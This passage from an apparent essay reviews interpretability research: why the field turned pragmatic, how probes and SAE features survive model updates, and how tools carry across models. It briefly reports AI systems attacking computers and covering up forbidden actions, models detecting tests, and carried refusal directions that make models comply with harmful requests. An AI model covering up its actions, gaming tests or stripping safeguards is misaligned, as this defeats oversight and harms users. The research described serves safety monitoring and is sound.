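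Nanda and colleagues think that most of what people learn about today's models won't be directly useful for safety later, because future models will be too different. They expect knowledge of which methods work to last. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether the direction from Sonnet 4.5 means anything in a later model, as long as researchers can compute a new one in the same way and it does the same job. Nanda and colleagues concede that much of the field's work transfers poorly, and they suggest giving priority to topics that have stayed relevant for years and across architectures. One of these is superposition, the mixing of concepts that sparse autoencoders are meant to undo.

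They describe ambitious work as one bet among several and say they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time and money. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, sounds more pessimistic when he speaks for himself. Introducing an interview with him, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field he once dreamed of is "probably dead".

### Anthropic's change of direction

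Anthropic has made a similar change. In the *Interpretability team priorities update* of 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that his team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. Over the past year, it had shifted substantially towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

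One reason was that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability to make sense of misaligned behaviour, to catch it during training and use, and to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. Lindsey also worried that people will be able to tell less from what models write as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In real incidents, Claude and other AI systems had attacked people's computer systems or tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and Lindsey considers this a natural question for interpretability. The team still does some basic science, including work that describes how models think at levels other than individual components.

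The change is compatible with Anthropic's 2027 goal of reliably detecting most model problems, which the company might reach without a complete account of any model. But Amodei had hoped for an MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and Anthropic's researchers no longer treat that as their main project. This makes it harder to cite the company as evidence that full understanding will arrive in time.

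Even practical researchers face the problem of changing models, because work that takes 18 months to become useful will often be used on a model that doesn't exist yet. They therefore need something that carries over to new models, whether a tool, a method or just experience.

### Interpretability as one layer of defence

In another 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argued against his earlier view that interpretability is a realistic way to make safeguards on powerful AI highly reliable. He now thinks no current approach is likely to do that. He still wants interpretability as one of several layers of defence, because it can fail in different ways from methods based only on a model's behaviour.

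Suppose, for example, that people reading a model's output miss 10% of its deceptive answers and a probe on its activations misses 30%. If the two fail independently, only 3% of the deceptive answers get past both. If an update then weakens the probe so that it misses 60%, 6% get past both, which is still fewer than the 10% that would get through without the probe. But if the probe misses every answer that fools the readers, it adds nothing, and 10% get through.

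Amodei and Nanda agree more here than their titles suggest. Amodei wanted scans to be an independent check, and Nanda argues that even an unreliable probe is worth having because it is independent. They differ over how far people could rely on such a check. Nanda thinks a clean scan should make a developer somewhat more confident in a model, but not enough to drop the other safeguards.

### When a tool fails without anyone noticing

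The main objection to relying on tools without understanding them is that a tool may stop working on the next version of a model without anyone noticing. Suppose Anthropic had subtracted the same direction from the activations of Sonnet 4.5's successor and measured 0% misaligned behaviour. The new model could be better behaved, or it could now detect tests in some other way, in which case subtracting the old direction did nothing and the model still behaved well because it detected the test.

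An explanation of how the model recognises tests would help to tell these apart, because researchers could check whether the same mechanism was still there. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply to the turn towards pragmatism, defends the goal of full understanding partly on the grounds that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. It also disputes that the ambitious programme has failed, citing progress in finding simpler circuits that match the network's computation more rigorously.

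Other critics think the pragmatic approach will change what researchers produce. According to *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), people judge interpretability tools against methods that need fewer resources and ignore a model's internals, so work survives if it wins that comparison, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Tools that describe activations in plain language can also hallucinate the thoughts they are supposed to report. A commenter on the DeepMind post objected to the planning itself, doubting that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues admit that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and want some of the field to keep doing it, but they think too many researchers already prefer it.

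Retesting every tool on every release is the obvious reply to the worry about unnoticed failure. Developers already do something similar with behavioural tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed sets of tasks that the company runs on successive generations of models to check whether known problems have returned.

But the tests can go out of date too. OpenAI found that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. In one of its studies, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the tests could rank models even though they mismeasured how often the models behaved well.

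Retesting also requires someone to know the right answer. This is easy for a probe that detects harmful requests, because people can write such requests and see whether the probe flags them. It is much harder for a probe meant to detect deception that nobody has yet caught. Researchers can fine-tune a copy of each new model to have a hidden goal and check whether their tools find it, but Nanda and colleagues warn that such models are artificial enough that results on them may not generalize. Retesting therefore answers the objection well when people can provoke the behaviour they are worried about, but poorly when the behaviour is rare or the model hides it.

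### Where the three positions part

Some of the disagreement is about how much understanding people need, and no experiment will settle that. The rest is about facts that researchers can at least partly check:

1. **What survives an update.** Someone who thinks understanding can keep up needs most findings to survive fine-tuning and quantization, or at least to need only small repairs. A pragmatist can accept heavy losses among the findings if the tools keep working, or fail in ways that a test would reveal.
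2. **What carries over to a newly trained model.** The pessimist expects researchers to start almost from nothing. The optimist hopes for general laws or for tools that people can move from one model to another, while the DeepMind team mainly needs its methods to work again.
3. **Whether people can study the change alone.** If they can, a new version costs only as much work as the update that produced it. If a change makes no sense without an account of the whole model, this saves little.
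4. **How release intervals compare with the time interpretation takes.** For full understanding, what counts is how long it takes to explain a model. For a pragmatist it is how long it takes to rebuild and retest a handful of tools, which could be far shorter.
5. **Whether more capable models are harder to read.** Hendrycks and Hiscott think that power and opacity increase together. Cammarata thinks that bigger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise.
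6. **Whether AI systems can do the interpreting.** All three positions would have to change if they could do it well and people could check their work. If people can't check it, Horvitz and West's worry about AI systems that build AI applies to the interpreters as well.

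## What survives when the same model is updated

Suppose researchers list a model's features in January, the company fine-tunes the model, and a new list in February shares only 40% of its entries with the old one. Two lists can differ this much even when the model hasn't changed, so before attributing the difference to fine-tuning, it helps to know how much the method's results vary on a single version.

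### Interpreting the same version twice

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), like the network it describes, starts training from random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model's activations in the same order, varying only these starting weights. Each SAE feature has one vector that determines when it is active and another that determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two SAEs once for each kind of vector, making the paired vectors as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

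By this standard, two SAEs for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Two for the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared only 30%. Many of the unmatched features were still interpretable. For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its closest match in the other SAE responded to word fragments. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

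Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a milder version of the problem in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Many features appeared in nearly every run, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and few fell in between. Part of the difference from the earlier result may come from their smaller dictionaries (about 16,000 features), since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between larger dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared only one of each feature's two vectors.

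The features that did not reappear mattered less. Removing them barely changed the SAE's reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable features. They often represented surface details, such as a particular string of letters. Together, though, they covered roughly the same region of activation space in every run, even though each run divided that region into different features. So researchers can sometimes reproduce a finding about a region even when they can't reproduce the individual features in it.

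Anyone who trains a new SAE on each version and compares the dictionaries has to subtract this baseline. At 30% or 42% agreement, most features would seem to have changed even if the company had re-released the same weights. Researchers can avoid this problem by applying the original probe or SAE, unchanged, to the updated model, because any difference in its readings then comes from the model.

### Frozen probes after twelve updates

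Duan ran the most systematic test of this kind, on the open models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The test applied four kinds of linear probe to the model's activations at the end of a user's prompt. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results to get a score. One kind was for detecting harmful requests, one for personal information and one for high-stakes situations. The fourth, the refusal probe, was for distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

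Duan trained each probe on the original model at six layers, five times per layer on different subsets of the examples. Duan then tested the probes, without retraining them, on twelve updated versions of the model. Five versions were quantized in different ways. Three had LoRA adapters (small added matrices), trained for general instruction-following, for safety and for removing personal information from text. Three more had the same adapters merged permanently into the weights. The last had a safety adapter trained with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model already in 4-bit form. Some quantized versions of Gemma weren't publicly available, which left 2,520 tests.

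The main measure was AUC (area under the curve). For a harmfulness probe, this is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1. Duan counted only probes that started at 0.75 or better, called a fall of 0.05 or more a big drop, and treated a probe below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Unusable afterwards |
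|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (five forms) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning holds for any cutoff between 0.03 and 0.07. Quantization causes big drops in fewer than 7% of tests, while every kind of fine-tuning causes them in more than 35%. Duan suggests that this is because quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning can freely shift its internal representations. LoRA and merged LoRA give nearly identical results, which shows that the drops come from the change in the model's computation and not from how the software serves the adapter.

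QLoRA's position as the worst update is less certain. The LoRA figure averages over three kinds of training, whereas the only QLoRA adapter was for safety. QLoRA's higher rate of big drops may therefore come partly from the safety training, not just from the 4-bit base weights.

The four probes also differed widely. Across all updates, 57% of the privacy probe's tests ended in a big drop, compared with 36% for harmfulness, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. These averages include quantization, which rarely harmed the probes and caused only 16 of the 768 big drops. Excluding quantization, at least 80% of the privacy probe's tests after fine-tuning ended in a big drop, compared with at most 12% for refusal.

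Duan offers two explanations for why fine-tuning disrupted the privacy probe. First, whether a text contains an actual phone number or address is a narrow detail, which the model may encode in directions that fine-tuning easily disturbs. Second, two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model to handle personal information differently. But safety training left the refusal probe comparatively stable, so training on a topic doesn't always break the probe for it.

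AUC can also make the damage look smaller than it would be in use. A company can't let a monitor raise false alarms on a large share of ordinary requests, so it has to set the alarm threshold high. With false alarms held to 1%, the high-stakes probe typically caught about 12 percentage points fewer of the cases it was meant to catch after an update, although its median AUC had fallen by only 0.014. (The high-stakes examples came from artificial templates, so the exact size of this effect may not carry over to real requests.)

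Developers may be able to prioritize what they retest. Duan trained a predictor to rank probes by how much they would degrade, using only information available before the update, such as each probe's original accuracy. For a type of update absent from its training data, the predictor's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual degradation, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of past averages. For a model absent from its training data, it was barely better than the table, which isn't surprising given that it was trained on only two models.

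### Whether the information moves or disappears

A probe can fail after an update because the model no longer represents the information the probe detects, or because the model now represents it in a different direction. If the information is gone, a new probe should fail as well. Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cases. The new probes typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, so in most of these cases the model still represented the information, but in a different direction.

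This makes a cheaper repair possible. Let $\phi(x)$ be the old version's activations for a prompt $x$ and $\phi'(x)$ the new version's. Duan ran the same prompts through both versions and looked for a map $A$ such that

$$A\,\phi'(x) \approx \phi(x),$$

and then applied the old probe to $A\,\phi'(x)$. In the earlier invented example, fine-tuning moved the average for harmful requests from (3, 1) to (2, 3) and the average for harmless ones from (1, 1) to (2, 1). A map that turns $(a, b)$ into $(b, a-1)$ puts both averages back where they were, and the old direction separates them again. Nobody has to label a prompt as harmful or harmless to find this map, because it only matches each prompt's new activations to its old ones.

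Duan tried this realignment in 216 cases. In 105 of them the probe had not degraded enough to need repair, and realignment was sufficient in the other 111. Success required recovering only half of the lost AUC or getting back above 0.70, but the probes usually recovered much more than that. The privacy probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 on the original model. Using a random rotation or pairing the wrong prompts made performance worse, so the recovery depended on using the right map.

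Realignment makes it much easier to keep up with updates. A single map for a layer repairs every probe that reads that layer, so adding probes to the layer doesn't require more maps. Realignment requires activations from both versions of the model, so a developer who deletes the old version's weights without saving its activations can't do it.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found the same pattern during continued training. Probes that had worked on a model fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, a larger drop than was typical in Duan's results. But an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) restored them in all nine cases, again without labels. Rotating the activations corrected only about half of the drift. Correcting the rest also required stretching or skewing the space along roughly 16 to 64 directions.

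A different approach is to build probes that are less sensitive to drift in the first place. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, each probe reads the angles between a prompt's activations and those of a few hundred fixed example texts, called anchors. A developer runs the anchors through the new version once, and the same probe then works on the new angles. If an update rotates all the activations together, the angles don't change. Given Dingeto's finding that rotation accounts for only half of the drift, one would expect this to help but not to solve the problem completely. Probes of this kind did hold up better than ordinary ones when the researchers quantized Qwen2.5 models or fine-tuned them on refusals. However, they used data from the same test set as Duan's refusal probe, the one that needed help least. (The main purpose of the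 method is to move probes between separately trained models.)

Retraining can also remove information from a model's activations. In another experiment, Dingeto trained a model to bring its activations closer to an imperfect reconstruction of them. The model predicted text as well as before, but even newly trained probes were less accurate, so no realignment could have recovered the information. A developer who monitored only the model's general performance would have missed the loss. Realignment without labels doesn't reveal it either, because checking the repaired probe's answers requires labelled examples.

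Dingeto also trained a model to keep chosen information readable. During further training of Pythia-160M, small linear predictors had to recover certain words from its activations, and their errors counted towards the model's training loss. New probes then detected those words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in a model without this training. Any harm to the model's text prediction was too small to distinguish from zero. This could make some tools much more durable, but it resembles what Amodei warned against, because the developer is training the model to be readable by a certain kind of instrument. Dingeto guarded against the obvious failure by measuring success only with independent probes.

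### How far the probe results go

Duan's 2,520 tests are not fully independent, because the merged adapters behave almost exactly like the unmerged ones and the five probes for each layer come from overlapping data. The fine-tuning varies most, but it includes only four training runs on each of two models. Duan repeated the safety training with different random seeds and got similar results, but other kinds of training could give different results.

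The updates in this experiment were also light, and none retrained all the weights or used reinforcement learning. Turning a base model into a reasoning model changes it far more. Dingeto's result gives some reason for optimism about repair after heavier training, but it comes from a research setting much smaller than a commercial release.

The kind of property the probes detect may matter more than either of these limits. All four detect a property of the user's text. A request for help with poisoning someone is harmful whichever version of the model processes it, and representing that harmfulness remains useful after an update. A deception probe, however, is meant to detect something about the model itself, which further training might change. If a realigned deception probe stops firing, the model may have become more honest, or it may now deceive in a way that involves different internal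 activity. Retesting can't easily distinguish these cases because reliable examples of deception are so hard to produce.

### Reusing a dictionary of features

An SAE needs more to stay the same in the new version than a probe does. A probe has to get one distinction right, but an SAE has thousands or millions of features, each of which should keep its meaning. Researchers can check whether the old SAE still reconstructs the model's activations, whether the same features are active on the same text, and whether a given feature still plays the same role. An SAE can do well on one of these checks and badly on another.

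The easiest thing to check is whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) still reconstructs the model's activations. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B by removing half of the weights in their attention and MLP layers. Pruning, like quantization, compresses a model without training it further. SAEs from the original models did only slightly worse on the pruned models than SAEs trained for them from scratch. Reusing an SAE could therefore save much of the computation needed to train a new one.

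But good reconstruction doesn't show that researchers still understand a model after it changes. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) applied an existing SAE to Gemma 3 1B after removing half of the model's weights. The share of variation that the SAE failed to reconstruct rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, and they conclude that people can keep using existing SAEs at this level of pruning. Yet the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, had risen from 64 to 34,020, which means it could barely predict text any more. The small rise in reconstruction error gave little sign of this damage.

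Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the pruned models and compared their features with the original ones. After they removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 67% of the original features still had a close match. But when they trained two SAEs on the same model from different starting weights, fewer than 4% of features matched. Pruning is very unlikely to make features match better than they do in an unchanged model, so the 67% is probably not a reliable measure of how many features survived.

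The likely explanation is that both SAEs in the pruning comparison had the same random starting weights, since the researchers compared runs labelled with the same seed. Features that moved little during training would then match regardless of what the model was doing. Paulo and Belrose suspected the same problem in earlier work that matched SAE features between neighbouring layers of a model. Shared starting weights would also explain the most surprising pruning result, that rare features survived far better than common ones. A rarely active feature gets little training, so it may stay close to where it began in both SAEs. When the starting weights differ, rarely active features tend to be the least likely to reappear. The 67% is therefore not a reliable measure of what survives pruning.

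In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) avoided this problem by keeping one set of SAEs frozen. Chopra fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, maths, safety and the use of software tools, with at most 2,000 examples each. The activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 everywhere. The pattern of active SAE features changed much more, especially late in the network. After training on logical inference, its similarity to the original pattern was 0.87 at layer 7 but only 0.56 at layer 22. For maths and safety, the similarity at layer 22 was about 0.71.

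Chopra suggests that fine-tuning targets narrow parts of the model's representation but may also affect others, because it disrupted unrelated features across the different tasks. The contrast between activations and features may be smaller than it looks. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 are 16 degrees apart, and the difference between them is 28% as long as either one, which is a substantial change. An SAE can also magnify small changes, because it switches a feature off when its value falls below a threshold.

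Features can keep their meaning even when an update changes which of them are active. If someone fine-tunes a model to solve maths problems step by step, its features for mathematical reasoning should be more active afterwards, and the dictionary built for the old version would correctly show what the training changed. To find out whether a feature still means the same thing, researchers have to look at what activates it in the new version and what happens when they change the feature.

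OpenAI researchers did this for a few important features in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), which studies how training on bad examples in one area can make a model malicious in others. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. They took an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the base model from which OpenAI made GPT-4o, and applied it to the finished chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning.

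One feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", stood out. In the base model it responded most strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters, and in the chat model it responded to prompts that try to get around safety rules, often by asking the model to play such a character. Adding the feature's direction to the original chat model made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed those answers. So a feature from the base model kept a recognisable meaning and a causal role through OpenAI's post-training and then another round of fine-tuning.

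This is much better evidence of survival than a reconstruction score, but it covers few features. Wang and colleagues chose 1,000 of the 2.1 million features because these features became more active after the harmful training, then kept the ten that controlled the behaviour best. Features that had stopped working would not have passed this selection. The experiment shows that some features survive heavy post-training, including one that matters for safety, but it doesn't show what share of the dictionary survives.

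### Circuits and explanations of single decisions

A finding about a circuit is harder to preserve than one about a feature, because it covers both which components do something and how they are connected. Fine-tuning could leave the first head of the induction circuit unchanged but change how the second uses that head's output. Another head could also take over the same function, and the old circuit diagram would then be wrong even though the model behaved as before.

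Duan's probes can't distinguish these cases. When a new probe recovers 98% of the lost performance, the information is still present at that layer, but any set of earlier components might have put it there. Realignment has the same limit, since it translates the activations at one layer without showing how the model computes them. A causal test such as the one on the toxic persona is more informative because it shows that later layers still respond to the direction in the same way, but it doesn't show which components write to that direction.

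Because an update keeps the architecture, researchers know where to start looking for a known circuit. They can disable the same heads in the new version and see whether the behaviour breaks. They can also copy a component's activations from one version into the other and check whether the rest of the network still uses them. These checks are easier than discovering the circuit, but researchers have to repeat them for each circuit, whereas a single realignment repairs a whole collection of probes.

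Another kind of finding explains a single decision, such as why a bank's system flagged a payment. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tested whether such explanations still hold after retraining. The study used an isolation forest, a collection of random decision trees that detects unusual cases, to look for fraud in online payments. Each explanation listed the facts about a payment that had most influenced its score. To test an explanation, Ozechi replaced the top five facts with typical values and measured how much the score changed.

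Ozechi tested the original model's explanations on retrained models. These old explanations had 72% to 77% of the effect of explanations made for the retrained models, and about 14 to 16 times the effect of five facts chosen at random. The shortfall didn't grow over four successive periods, so using old explanations seemed to reduce the effect by a fixed amount.

An isolation forest differs from a neural network in ways that make an explanation more likely to survive retraining. The payment amount is the same column in the data before and after retraining, whereas a direction in a neural network's activation space can come to mean something else. The retrained models also learned mostly from old data. By the last period, 60% of their training data was still the original model's, which may be why the gap never widened. Even under these favourable conditions, about a quarter of the explanatory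 effect was lost.

### Estimating the survival share

These results give a first rough value for the survival share $s$ of probes. If a probe survives whenever its AUC falls by less than 0.05, $s$ is about 0.98 for quantization and 0.57 for LoRA. Under the earlier formula, where a stock of findings levels off at $g/(1-s)$, adding 100 new probes per version would give a stock of more than 5,000 for quantization and about 230 for LoRA. After realignment, $s$ in Duan's tests is close to 1 for both. The limit on the developer is then the work of checking the probes rather than rebuilding them.

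The formula wrongly treats every finding as equally likely to fail. After fine-tuning, privacy probes mostly fail and refusal probes mostly survive. If the same fragile probes fail each time, a second update does less damage than the first, because only the sturdier ones are left. Duan tested only one update at a time, so this is still a guess. Realignment offers some protection even if the drift builds up, as long as the information is still in the model. A developer who has kept the original model can map the fifth version back to it without going through the four in between.

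Researchers can't yet make the same kind of estimate for features or circuits. For features, the seed results show that comparing two newly trained dictionaries can badly understate survival, while the pruning results show that a shared seed can overstate it. Frozen dictionaries avoid both errors, but researchers would have to test the causal role of a random sample of features, not just the ten most useful. For circuits, they would have to repeat the original interventions on each new version. Until they do, a circuit diagram made before an update is best treated as a hypothesis about the updated model.

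## What carries over to a newly trained model

A newly trained model starts from new random weights, so researchers can't look for an old finding in the same place, the way they can after an update. Findings can carry over only if separately trained networks learn similar things.

### Do separately trained networks converge?

Chris Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that similar features and circuits form in different networks, an idea they called universality. Their evidence came from image-recognition networks, several of which had developed neurons that detect curves. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues went further with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, whether they learn from text or images. Under this hypothesis, for example, a language model and an image model would both place cats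 closer to dogs than to bridges.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the evidence for larger models becoming more alike was an artefact of how researchers measured similarity. A common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares how two models arrange the same inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1. Unrelated activations also get a positive score, which rises as the activation lists get longer relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 32-layer models allow 1,024 comparisons and two 80-layer models allow 6,400, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance. Larger models tend to have longer activation lists and more layers, so they could seem to converge even if they didn't.

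To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data to match each caption with an unrelated image, and counted only the similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure based only on which inputs are nearest neighbours. So more capable models seem to be more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, but not in how far apart they place them.

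Two language models should have more in common than a language model and a vision model. Armstrong and colleagues found an average CKA of 0.84 between the middle layers of different language models, and 0.01 after shuffling. But a score well above the shuffled baseline doesn't show that the models have learned the same things. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models and found an average CKA of 0.86 when their weights were still random and 0.61 after training. Some of the similarity evidently comes from the architecture. A more direct test is whether a tool that works in one model also works in another.

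### Carrying a tool into another model

Armstrong and colleagues ran this test on the 11 chat models in which they had built refusal directions. The models have 1 billion to 72 billion weights and come from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral). A tool from each model can be tested on the other ten, which makes 110 pairs.

For each pair, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and used ridge regression, which minimizes error plus a penalty for large coefficients, to fit a linear map from the source's activations to the target's. This resembles realignment after fine-tuning, except that the two models never shared any weights. They then took a tool built in the source, sent it through the map and applied it to the target, without any labels from the target.

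The three tools were the refusal direction, a correctness direction for choosing between the answers to a multiple-choice question, and a probe that separates positive from negative film reviews. The correctness direction came from comparing the activations for right and wrong answers to 50 labelled questions.

They measured success as recovery, the share of the effect of the target's own tool that the carried tool reproduces:

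$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}.$$

Here $E_0$ is the result without any tool, $E_{\text{native}}$ the result with the target's own tool, and $E_{\text{carried}}$ the result with the carried one. Suppose a model normally refuses 2% of harmless requests. If it refuses 82% when researchers add its own refusal direction and 42% when they add a carried one, recovery is (42 − 2)/(82 − 2) = 40/80, or 50%.

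Recovery depended heavily on which prompts they used to fit the map:

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, science questions | Correctness, common misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| The same, plus prompts of the tool's own kind | 102% | 88% | 98% |

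Including 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests in the map's training data was enough for the carried refusal direction to recover 102% of the effect of the target's own direction, meaning it caused slightly more refusals. Random directions of the same size recovered at most 1%, so the effect didn't come simply from disturbing the models. The sentiment probe was similarly 82% accurate when the map was fitted on ordinary questions and 90% accurate once the training data included reviews, which matched the targets' own probes.

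In one case, the researchers used a map fitted between the models to transfer a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama-3.1-70B, then asked Llama for three jobs related to computer programming. Llama listed the jobs as usual when they had fitted the map only on ordinary questions, but said it couldn't help when they had added harmful and harmless requests to the map's training data.

Carried directions could also remove refusal. A single carried direction had 82% of the effect of the target model's own direction. When Armstrong and colleagues instead mapped a separate direction for every layer, the models still refused only 9% of harmful requests, compared with 8% using the targets' own directions.

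Model size and family made almost no difference to refusal recovery once the map was fitted on suitable prompts. A direction from a Llama model with 1 billion weights recovered 101% in one with 70 billion, and average recovery was the same within families as across them. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) reports less even results with its own mapping method. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B got two larger Llama models to comply with 84% and 89% of harmful requests, but two Qwen models with only 20% and 29%. Two targets per family are too few to tell whether the change of family explains the gap or Qwen models are difficult targets. Armstrong and colleagues found some evidence that Qwen models are difficult, since Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest refusal recovery of any target (12%) when the map was fitted on ordinary questions.

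### Why the choice of prompts matters

A map can learn how two models correspond only along directions in which its training data varies. In an invented example, each model has two activations and the models agree exactly, so a perfect map would change nothing. The refusal direction is (3, 4) in both. Ordinary questions change the first activation a lot but the second only a little, since the second responds mainly to harmful requests.

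Let $v_i$ be the total squared variation of the training prompts in activation $i$, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the ridge penalty. Because of the penalty, the fitted map multiplies activation $i$ by

$$\frac{v_i}{v_i + \lambda}$$

instead of by 1. If $\lambda = 1$, this factor is 0.9 for $v_i = 9$, 0.5 for $v_i = 1$ and 0 for an activation that never varies. With ordinary questions, (3, 4) becomes (3 × 0.9, 4 × 0.5), or (2.7, 2.0). Its length falls from 5 to 3.36, and the coverage score is the ratio of the two lengths, 0.67.

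| Prompts used to fit the map | $v_1$ | $v_2$ | Carried direction | Coverage | Angle from (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems only | 1 | 0 | (1.5, 0) | 0.30 | 53° |
| Ordinary questions | 9 | 1 | (2.7, 2.0) | 0.67 | 17° |
| Ordinary questions plus harmful and harmless requests | 9 | 9 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.90 | 0° |

The change in angle matters, but the loss of length doesn't, because researchers rescale the direction before they use it. With ordinary questions, the map tilts the direction because it shrinks the second activation more than the first. Adding harmful requests removes the tilt.

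For a real network, let $X$ hold the source model's activations on the map's training prompts (with their average subtracted), and let $\delta$ be the tool, written as a row of numbers. The coverage score is

$$q = \frac{\lVert \delta\,(X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X \rVert}{\lVert \delta \rVert}.$$

Armstrong and colleagues proved that if the two models correspond linearly on the relevant prompts, the angle $\theta$ between the carried tool and the target's own satisfies, on average over random noise,

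$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1 - q^2},$$

where $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. In the best case, $\kappa = 1$, a coverage of 0.995 keeps the angle below 6 degrees, while a coverage of 0.88 guarantees only 28 degrees. These are the average values they measured for refusal with and without the harmful and harmless requests. For maths problems alone, coverage was 0.46.

Recovery varied with coverage almost as if there were a threshold. Refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those with coverage below 0.8 recovered 4%. Across more than 16,000 runs, the correlation between coverage and recovery was about 0.7 for refusal and correctness and 0.45 for sentiment.

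Coverage also explains an earlier failure. For *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026), three of the same researchers fitted maps between 20 pairs of models on one kind of reasoning problem, and every map failed on another kind. In the newer experiments, a map fitted on one of nine domains usually predicted activations in the others less accurately than guessing each domain's average. A single map fitted on all nine did about as well in each domain as a map fitted on that domain alone. But training prompts on the right topic aren't enough. The ordinary questions already included 600 from the science dataset, yet the map recovered only 16% of the gain on that dataset, because the correctness direction is applied to activations from a question together with a possible answer.

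A developer can calculate coverage without any labels from the new model. But apart from the choice of $\lambda$, coverage depends only on the source model, so it doesn't measure whether the new model represents the concept in a corresponding way. If the new model represented deception quite differently, a deception probe from the source model could have coverage close to 1 and still fail on the new model.

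### What the transfer experiment leaves out

The recovery formula divides by the effect of the target model's own tool, so Armstrong and colleagues had to leave out targets whose own tool didn't work well enough. They excluded Mistral-7B for refusal and two of the smallest models for the science questions. A new model that handled refusal without a usable direction would also drop out of the average instead of lowering it.

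Carrying over a refusal direction doesn't save any labelling either. Fitting the map took 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, and a direction built in the target model from those same requests recovered 97%. The result is useful mainly as evidence that refusal works similarly in different models. For the science questions, carrying over the correctness direction replaced about 25 labelled questions, which most developers could easily write.

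The saving would matter more for a concept with few reliable examples, such as deception. But to fit the map, researchers would need prompts on which the models are sometimes deceptive.

All three tools are single directions, and nobody knows whether SAE features or circuits would carry over in the same way. Researchers also have to know the concept beforehand, so this method can't reveal an ability or habit that only the new model has. All 11 models are open transformers released in 2024, and a company's next model could differ from its predecessor more than these models differ from one another.

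### When random directions work almost as well

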